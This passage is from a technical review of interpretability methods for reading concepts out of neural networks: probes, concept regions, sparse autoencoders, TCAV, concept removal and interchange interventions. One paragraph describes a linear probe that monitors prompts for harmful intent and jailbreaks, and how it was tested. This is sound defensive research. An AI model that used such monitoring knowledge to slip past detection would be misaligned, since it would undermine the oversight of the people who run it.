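McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from sets of human concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This hints at what the network uses, but the researchers stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

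The probes usually recovered the concepts only in part. A poor prediction could mean that AlphaZero lacks the concept, that it encodes the concept in a way a weighted sum can't recover, or that its version of the concept differs from Stockfish's. The last possibility is serious because a chess engine's formula for "king safety" simplifies what a grandmaster means by the term.

### Ambition, envy and grammar in language models

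Abstract concepts are harder to label. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, looked for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open language models. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts that followed the same sentence pattern, one with the concept and one without it. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah needs her followers to see something. GPT-4o also checked the labels, using instructions the researchers had refined until its labels matched human ones more than 90% of the time.

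In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activation detected ambition with 81% accuracy in the first layer and 92% in the last, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the probe on shuffled labels reduced its accuracy to around 50%, so its success wasn't just due to being flexible enough to fit any labels.

A simpler comparison is more worrying because a probe that ignored word order and context still reached 87%. It used only the average of the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before any processing. So most of the success on these short texts could come from which words they contain, such as "aim" and "million".

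Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that longer texts show that the model does more than this. They tested the probes on 50 stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appeared in only two sentences. On average, the score from the latest token rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere, while the score from a running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. But an average over the whole story is bound to dilute the effect of two sentences. Averaging the word vectors of the current sentence alone would have been a fairer comparison and might well have tracked the concept too.

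Researchers can also follow when more clearly defined concepts emerge. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* covers 12 concepts in two small Pythia models, including parts of speech, types of named entity and how common a word is. To discount memorisation, the researchers trained a second probe on random labels, keeping each word's label the same throughout, and subtracted its score from that of the probe trained on the real labels.

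One case studied in particular detail was whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are*". Decodability rose fastest at around training step 300 of 143,000. The model's own preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400, so the concept became readable well before it made its largest difference to behaviour. After about 1,000 steps the probe reached 93% accuracy, only 8 percentage points above a simple baseline that looked only at the last token before the verb.

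A concept can stay encoded in a network after its influence on the answers has faded. The models' predictions came closest to simple word frequencies at training step 128 or 256 and then moved away as the models learned to use context, but probes could still read word frequency from the activations long afterwards.

The researchers also tested whether training pressure on a concept comes before the rise in its decodability. They measured how sensitive the training error was to changes along the concept's directions, relative to changes along the random-label probe's directions. The first clear peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and for nine in the larger one. But the point at which half of the total sensitivity had accumulated came before the steepest rise for only four concepts in each model, so the order depends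 on how the timing of training pressure is defined.

### Do models group objects as people do?

Another approach compares whole systems of concepts instead of looking for one concept at a time. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) gave models three objects at a time and had them pick the odd one out. It used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, to score each object on 66 dimensions, so that objects the models treated as similar received similar scores. People could interpret many of the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. The scores also corresponded to activity in several areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, faces and places.

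This is good evidence that the models' answers follow human categories, but weaker evidence about their activations, because the 66 numbers summarise the models' choices and were not read from a layer. The models were also trained on human writing, which contains many sentences that group cats with dogs and hammers with saws. Their agreement with people therefore can't show that a system trained without such data would arrive at the same categories.

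### Good predictions without the expected concept

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) reports one of the clearest negative results. The researchers trained a network of the type used for language models on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very well. They wanted to know whether it had also learned anything equivalent to gravitational force, which determines a planet's motion in Newtonian mechanics and depends on the bodies' masses and the distance between them.

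Researchers gave the network a small amount of further training, this time to predict the forces. A network that already organised its predictions around Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its force predictions, the result made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seemed to rely on rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else.

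The method tests how a network extends what it has learned to a new task, not what a probe could read from its activations, so force might still be decodable to some extent. But the result undermines the inference that a network that predicts well has the concept we would use. Similarly, Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them by gravity.

Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. For that task, the full position matters less than which moves are legal next.

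### Linear and non-linear encoding

A yes-or-no concept is linearly encoded if comparing a weighted sum of the activations to a threshold can show whether the concept is present. If a concept is present when exactly one of two units is active, no weighted sum of the two can detect it this way, although a very small non-linear classifier could. Examining the units one at a time could also miss the concept, because each unit may be active equally often with and without it.

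The chess and language studies show that many human concepts are linearly encoded, at least approximately. They provide much less evidence about how common non-linear encoding is, because they used linear probes almost exclusively. When a linear probe fails, the concept may be missing or encoded in another form. The result can also depend on how the concept is labelled. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, linear probes did poorly when pieces were labelled "black" and "white" but well once researchers relabelled them "mine" and "yours".

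Linear probes can also work with far fewer numbers than the full activations contain. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed Llama-3-8B's activations from 4,096 numbers to 80, each a mixture of the originals. Probes for ambition still reached 80% accuracy in a middle layer and 88% in the last, compared with 91% and 92% for the full activations. The information seems to lie in a fairly small part of activation space, though not in a single unit.

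### What a fixed list leaves out

Most of these searches started from a list of concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. A unit that matches nothing on the list may be meaningless, or it may detect something the list lacks. So although 5% of the listed concepts were matched in VGG-16, that figure doesn't tell us what share of the network's features are human concepts.

The choice of concepts on the list can also affect how a match is interpreted. In AlexNet, the automatic procedure labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. Knauer and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis by dividing its association with that diagnosis by the sum of its associations with all listed diagnoses, so a shorter list tends to make the same neuron look more selective.

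A list of human concepts is particularly narrow for a system that plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. They then extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's activations without a predefined list and kept only those they could teach to another AI system. McGrath's probes, which used human concepts and positions from human games, were very unlikely to find these concepts.

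Another way to do without a list is to define concepts by their effect on the answer. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, treated a concept as a combination of input parts that has an effect only when all of them are present. In the sentence "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. For a set *S* of input parts, they define the effect as

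*I*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*T*⊆*S*</sub> (−1)<sup>|*S*|−|*T*|</sup> *v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>)

where *v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) is the network's output when only the parts in *T* are visible. For two parts, this is the output with both visible, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither.

The effects of all possible sets add up to the network's output whatever the network has learned, so the sum alone isn't evidence of what it has learned. Li and Zhang found that only about 20 to 80 sets per input had a considerable effect, which is about 2% to 8% of the 1,024 sets possible with ten parts. The method needs no list of concepts, but someone has to divide the input into parts. For three-dimensional shapes such as motorbikes, Li and Zhang used parts that human annotators had already marked, including the seat, the light and the front wheel. One of the sets with a considerable effect combined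 the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame, which English has no single word for.

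## How is a concept read out of a trained network as an extra output?

To add a concept output to a trained network, a developer usually leaves its weights unchanged and trains a small reader on its activations. The developer defines the concept, collects labelled examples, records the network's activations on them, chooses a layer, fits the reader, sets a threshold and attaches the reader as a second output.

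### Defining the concept by examples

In practice, the user defines a concept with examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) has the user supply positive examples of a concept, such as zebras for stripes, and negative ones, such as cows. The reader learns whatever separates the two sets, so the negatives matter as much as the positives. If every striped animal is a zebra and every plain one a cow, the reader may learn "zebra" instead of "stripes". Adding tigers to the positives and lions to the negatives would help to rule that out.

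In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added harder negative examples to their tests of language-model readers. For each concept, they looked for related words with a second meaning and had another language model write texts using that meaning. For the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, such a text could be about a dental bridge.

Some concepts, such as shape, have more than two values. A developer can train a separate yes-or-no reader for each shape, but *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) points out that these readers may label one figure as both a square and a circle. A single reader that has to choose one shape avoids this.

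The examples that define a concept can come from outside the network's training data. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, imagine a network that predicts people's jobs from photographs. Pictures of clinics can define the concept "clinic" for this network even if nobody has labelled the jobs of the people in them.

### What labels cost

Labeling is usually the main expense. The Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, a standard test for concept methods, has 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no labels each, about 3.7 million in total. Reading a concept out of a trained network can take far fewer labels, because the network has already learned useful features. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. A program can compute some labels, such as those for the chess concepts in AlphaZero, but medical concepts may need a specialist to label them.

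For text, a language model can write the training examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, wrote the positive half. The negative half consisted of ordinary responses from the model under study and could be reused for many concepts. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost less than one cent, and those for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. However, a reader trained on these examples may also learn the writing model's mistakes and habits.

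### Recording activations and choosing a layer

The developer runs each example through the backbone and stores the activation. With a convolutional layer, they can average each unit's map over the picture. A language model produces one activation for each token, so there are more options for what to store. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly used the last token's activation, which can draw on all the text before it.

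Another option is to let the reader learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues also fitted readers of the form

score = Σ<sub>t</sub> *s*<sub>t</sub> (*v* · *a*<sub>t</sub>), with *s*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*q* · *a*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(*q* · *a*<sub>u</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the activation at token *t*. The vector *v* reads the concept, and *q* determines how much weight each token gets. If only one sentence in a long text mentions a wheel, *q* can put most of the weight on that sentence's tokens.

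The best layer depends on the concept and the network, so developers usually try several. They fit a reader to each layer, choose the reader that is most accurate on validation examples not used for fitting, and measure its accuracy on a third set, the test examples. Choosing the layer by its test score would make the reported accuracy too high, because with enough layers, one will score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues found that layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B worked best on average over 113 datasets.

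### The linear probe

The most common reader is the linear probe, which computes a probability *p* that the concept is present:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

The vector *w* is the probe's concept direction and has one weight for each number in the activation. The constant *b* is added to *w* · *a*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and a probe for "wheel" has *w* = (0, 4) and *b* = −2. A picture with the activation *a* = (1.2, 1) gives *w* · *a* = 0 × 1.2 + 4 × 1 = 4. Adding *b* leaves 2, and σ(2) = 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% probability that the picture contains a wheel. The first number has no effect because its weight is 0, so the probability is above 50% whenever the second number is above 0.5.

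Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that make the following loss as small as possible over *n* labelled examples:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [*y*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)] + λ‖*w*‖²

The label *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the concept is present in example *i* and 0 if not. The picture above adds −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13 to the sum if it contains a wheel and −log 0.12 ≈ 2.13 if it doesn't, so the loss is high for confident mistakes. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe that already separates the examples perfectly could keep lowering its loss by scaling up *w* and *b*, which would only make it overconfident.

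An even simpler method, which requires no fitting, takes the average activation of the positive examples, subtracts that of the negative examples, and uses the difference as *w*. If pictures with wheels average (1, 0.9) and pictures without them average (1, 0.1), the difference is (0, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the *w* above.

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a reader scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference of averages scored 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, a gap that was not significant. More elaborate readers don't seem to help much with language models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the linear probe with four alternatives, including small neural networks, and the linear probe was best most often.

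Linear probes can detect a concept as complex as harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained a probe on about 4,000 prompts to a Gemma model. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model comply. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but only a harmless request about it, such as counting its words. The probe's AUROC was 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests about harmful text.

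### Setting the threshold and attaching the output

To output "present" or "absent", the developer must choose a threshold for *p*. A threshold of 0.5 can be a bad choice if the concept is much rarer in use than in the training examples. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the others. That makes 495 false alarms, so only 15% of the flagged messages are harmful. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the concept is.

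Wu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases caught). A lower threshold is better for a developer who considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm.

Attaching the probe takes little extra computation, because the network already computes the activation and the probe adds only one multiplication for each number in it. For Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the model has about eight billion. The task head still receives the same activation, so the network's answer doesn't change.

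### Concepts that no straight line separates

A network can separate its classes linearly without linearly separating a concept that several classes share. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose that in a layer with two numbers, tigers lie around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). The task head can tell the four classes apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

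Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore describe a concept by a region instead of a direction. They start from a measure of closeness, such as κ(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−‖*a* − *a*′‖²), and define the concept's density at an activation as

ρ(*a*) = (average κ to the positive examples) − (average κ to the negative examples)

With one example of each animal, the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra and about −0.48 at the lion and the cow, so its sign classifies all four correctly. For larger sets of examples, the researchers use a support vector classifier, which works similarly but keeps only some of the examples.

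They tested the method on networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds, again leaving the networks unchanged. The regions detected concepts in new examples considerably more accurately than linear readers did, especially in later layers. The researchers also calculated what share of each class fell inside a concept's region. This share correlated with the true share of examples that had the concept at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the score of an older method based on linear directions, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But that score measures how often a step along the concept direction raises the class's probability, not how common the concept is, so the accuracy results are better evidence for regions than these correlations are.

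Sometimes a linear reader works well enough that a region isn't necessary. Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network that predicts whether men with prostate cancer will die of it. Linear readers recovered the doctors' five cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors compute the grade.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili use a copy of the network's upper layers to read out the concept. They start the copy with the original weights and train it to detect the concept, while keeping the layers below it fixed. They argue that if this copy can't detect the concept, the concept can't have influenced the answer, because the network has no better way of extracting it. That follows only if training finds the best possible weights for the copy. A successful detection is also hard to interpret, because the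 retrained copy may compute something that the original layers never do.

### Linking concept outputs by logic

If a program knows how concepts are related, it can combine several concept outputs to explain a network's answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite connected networks to an ontology, a list of concepts with logical rules between them, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021). They trained three networks to recognise three types of train in simple drawings. Under the ontology's rules, a train that is both long and a freight train is a long freight train, and every long freight train is of type B. If the concept outputs indicate "long train" and "freight train" and the network classifies the train as type B, the program can derive that classification from the rules and show the steps to the user.

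The readers, called mapping networks, are single units or small three-layer networks. Each used 800 training and 200 validation examples. Accuracy ranged from 94% to 99.5% across 12 pairings of a network with a concept relevant to its task. Mapping networks typically did better than new image networks trained for the same concepts, especially when labels were scarce. They did badly on concepts irrelevant to the task, such as open-roofed wagons, which no reader could detect from any of the three networks.

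Most readers also needed only a small part of the roughly 10,500 available activation values. A reader for "war train" reached 97.2% accuracy using all of them, and 99.3% using just four, chosen by an automatic search for the most useful values.

For 85.5% to 94.2% of the images, depending on the network, every derivation used only correct concept outputs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite say that the derivations are plausible justifications and may not show how the network reached its answer. They compare them to the reasons people give when asked about a choice afterwards.

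### Making the answer depend on the concept scores

A developer can also replace the task head with one that reads only concept scores. This is called a post-hoc bottleneck. The developer freezes the backbone, fits a reader π<sub>j</sub> for each of *k* concepts, computes the scores for all the training examples, and trains a simple new head *h* on them. The answer is then

*h*(π<sub>1</sub>(*a*), …, π<sub>k</sub>(*a*))

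If *h* is linear, anyone can read its weights. Suppose the score for "ambulance" is the wheel score plus three times the flashing-light score. A picture with a wheel score of 0.9 and a flashing-light score of 0.8 gets 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3. If a user sees that there is no flashing light and sets that score to zero, the total drops to 0.9. The backbone is unchanged, but the answers can differ from those of the original network.

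Kazhdan and colleagues' method, CME, has this structure, although they built it to analyse networks rather than replace them. It reads each concept from the layer that works best for it, so a colour can come from an early layer and a body part from a later one. It then trains a decision tree or a linear classifier to predict the network's answers from the concept scores. If the predictions are good, a user can inspect the tree to see how concepts might lead to answers.

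One network had to recognise combinations of shape and size in simple computer-drawn images. CME's version, built using concept labels for only 100 images plus unlabelled ones, was 99.3% accurate, compared with 100% for the original.

In a harder test, on birds, Kazhdan and colleagues used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and 15 labelled images for each of 200 species, or 3,000 images and 336,000 labels in total. The concept readers had an average F1 score of 86.3%. The original network identified the species correctly in 82.7% of the pictures, compared with 70.8% for the version that read only concept scores.

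Errors in the scores explain part of this loss. With 112 outputs per picture, some are likely to be wrong even if each is usually right, and a quarter of the test pictures had at least four wrong concepts. The list of concepts was rich enough, because a linear classifier given the *true* values of only 32 concepts identified over 96% of the birds. Kazhdan and colleagues also compared CME with a concept bottleneck model trained on concept labels from the start, which reached only 75.7%. They therefore concluded that the original network must rely partly on information outside the 112 concepts.

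### Sparse autoencoders: directions first, names later

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts to begin with. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. In its basic form, it computes

*z* = max(0, *W*<sub>e</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>e</sub>) and *â* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

and training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λΣ|*z*<sub>i</sub>|. The first term rewards an accurate copy *â* of the activation, and the second pushes most of the numbers in *z* to zero. Each number in *z* is called a latent and has its own direction, given by a column of *W*<sub>d</sub>. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average.

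Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. They usually name the concept by giving another language model the texts on which the latent is most active and having it write a short description. This takes many activations but no concept labels. *Position* (2025) contrasts this with concept bottleneck models, whose developers specify the concepts before training. A developer who has labels can use them to choose a latent. *SPARC* (2025) did this for 432 labels in the Open Images collection. For each label, it fitted a single-input probe, σ(*wz*<sub>i</sub> + *b*), to individual latents and kept the latent with the lowest loss.

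SAEs did worse than plain probes in the main comparisons of 2025. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the descriptions of SAE latents, which should have given SAEs an advantage, but those latents averaged an AUROC of only 0.695, compared with 0.940 for the linear probe. When they used the training labels to pick the best latent for each concept, the average rose to 0.917. So most of the gap came from inaccurate descriptions, and most concepts had a fairly good latent. All these scores may overstate how well the methods detect concepts, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on the same machine-written texts.

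Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs more help by using labels to select up to 128 latents for each task and fitting a linear probe to those. Their 113 tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline appeared on the front page. The SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. On average, they didn't help when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, which is where the researchers had expected SAEs to be useful.

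Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to weight.

The results for harmful intent were similar. Smith and colleagues found that no single latent could fit even the training data well. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activation also did worse than one on the activation itself, which suggests that the SAE discards some relevant information. As *Position* notes, the latents can't contain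 more information about a concept than the activation does, so they could only help by making that information easier to use.

More recent work hasn't overturned these findings. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), probes sorted pictures into 100 classes fairly accurately from either the raw activations or the SAE latents. For the image model BLIP, every accuracy was above 90%. Using SAE latents therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy much, at least when the probe can use all the latents and the classes are ordinary objects. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reused the 113 text tasks to test a related method that also builds activations from a few directions. With one or five latents, it performed about as well as the best SAEs, but this doesn't show whether either can match a plain probe. The claim in the title of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that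 SAEs can outperform simple baselines is about changing a model's behaviour, not detecting concepts.

A linear probe is thus the better choice for a concept that the developer can already name and label. SAEs make more sense when nobody knows yet which concepts to look for. Smith and colleagues discovered through one SAE latent that all the questions in their training data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. They removed this and similar accidental differences before training the linear probe, which probably helped the probe on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to discover that, in a dataset of human- and machine-written texts, the machine-written ones were more likely to end in a full stop. They then found that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same discovery, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million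 tokens of other text.

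## Does the network use the concepts that can be read from it?

A concept output can be perfectly accurate even if the network doesn't use the concept for its task. For example, the wheel probe on the two-number layer gave the activation (1.2, 1) an 88% probability of a wheel. Suppose the task head computes its "ambulance" score as five times the first number, which gives 6 for this picture. Setting the second number to zero lowers the probe's output from 0.88 to σ(−2) = 0.12, but the ambulance score stays at 6 because it doesn't depend on the second number.

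The probe would be just as accurate if the task head did use the second number, so its accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

### Concepts the task never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes could still read a grammatical property from networks trained on a task for which it was useless. The networks received two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it can't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses.

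They then froze the networks and fitted probes for tense, using different verbs in the training and test sentences so that the probes couldn't succeed by memorising verbs. For one kind of network, the tense probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after mixed training, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was also similar after the two kinds of training for probes of whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%) and whether the object was singular or plural (75.5% and 76.1%).

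Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors and the full collection, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same after past-tense training (63.1%) as after mixed training (63.8%). In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letter of a string, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

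So a network can encode a property that was not useful for its training task. It might still use that property, because its answers to new sentences could depend on tense by accident. Checking this requires changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The slope along a concept direction

The weakest of the common tests considers only a tiny change. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It has four steps:

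1. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the concept's examples, such as photographs of striped things, from those of random pictures. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction *v*.
2. For each picture of a class, such as "zebra", compute the slope of the class score *g*<sub>k</sub> along that direction:

   *S*(*x*) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [*g*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + ε*v*) − *g*<sub>k</sub>(*a*)] / ε = ∇*g*<sub>k</sub>(*a*) · *v*

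3. Calculate the share of the class's pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
4. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures in step 1. Reject the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because even two random sets of pictures yield a direction. In one network, dots seemed to affect the zebra score at one layer until this test ruled them out. In the wheel example, *v* is (0, 1) and the gradient of the ambulance score is (5, 0), so the slope is zero. If the task head added twice the second number to the ambulance score, the slope would be 2 for every picture and the TCAV score would be 1.

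Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate separately how much each relied on two cues, the picture and a caption. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The results suggested that all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while their reliance on the picture for cucumbers varied with how often the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people instead judged the networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the answer, they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time.

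Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades an eye disease caused by diabetes. For the mild grade, the score was fairly high for aneurysms, which doctors associate with a more advanced grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the score helped identify a plausible cause of these errors.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. A task head that added only a thousandth of the second number to the ambulance score would also get a TCAV score of 1. The slope also measures only the effect of a tiny change. If a class score has levelled off because a picture already contains plenty of stripes, adding slightly more stripe does not change the score, although removing all the stripes might change the network's answer.

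### Removing a concept

Removing the concept altogether tests for larger effects. The experiments on scene classifiers did this by silencing units, but many concepts are spread over many units. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed directions instead. For a direction *u* of length 1, the new activation is

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

With *u* = (0, 1), this turns (1.2, 1) into (1.2, 0), the change that left the ambulance score at 6. Removing one direction is rarely enough in a real network, because a new probe can find the concept again in what remains. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept fitting linear probes and removing their directions until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

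The researchers studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the first experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT got about 94% of words right. The researchers removed the directions that encoded grammatical properties and named entities (labels such as "person" or "place") from its last layer, whose activations consist of 768 numbers. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

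| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Words right, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
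| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly matters, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. Probes could also read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

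The kinds of mistakes BERT makes are more informative than the number. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the word to be predicted, so that BERT had to infer it from context. After they removed information about the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, the number where BERT predicted a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. For example, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and". A model that lacks information about parts of speech would be expected to make these mistakes, so the result comes close to meeting Yetman's requirement that behaviour vary with an internal state in a way that fits the state's content.

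Removing a concept can also remove other information. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retraining the step that predicts the word. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the other properties and almost fully (to 92.7%) for the 45 parts of speech. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removed directions must have carried other information.

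Removal can also take away too little, because the procedure erases only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points lower than before, because the later layers had rebuilt it from what was left. So when removing a concept has little effect, the network may have recovered the concept and still be using it.

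The result can also depend on the layer. Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer made no difference when the word was visible, but removing them from some middle layers lowered accuracy when the word was hidden. A drop in accuracy doesn't show where the network processes a property, however. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that removing part of speech from an early layer would harm the answers even if the network only processed it several layers later.

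### Swapping a concept between two inputs

A stronger test changes the concept's value and predicts the new answer. This is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the concept. Then the researcher runs the network on a second input, the base, replaces the same part of its activation with the recorded one, and lets the network finish. If the concept lies along a single direction *u*, the new activation is

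*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a*<sub>base</sub> + ((*a*<sub>source</sub> − *a*<sub>base</sub>) · *u*)*u*

Suppose a language model has to continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesis is that the model first determines whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. To test this, a researcher can run the model on "Tom and Ana bought a lamp. Tom gave it to", where the giver is named first, and copy only that fact into the model's processing of the Juana sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "Kristi". The answer "Ana" would mean that the swap had also copied a name, and a nonsense word would mean that it had only broken something. Removing a concept separates these cases less well, because the hypothesis then predicts only that the answers get worse.

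A hypothesis about several concepts and how they combine amounts to a small algorithm. If swaps in the network always have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues developed the usual method of searching for one, distributed alignment search, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The method assigns a fixed number of coordinates to each concept and uses gradient descent to find a rotation of activation space in which swapping those coordinates has the predicted effect. Its score is the share of new swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

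### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known case in which researchers showed that a network both encodes a concept and uses it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

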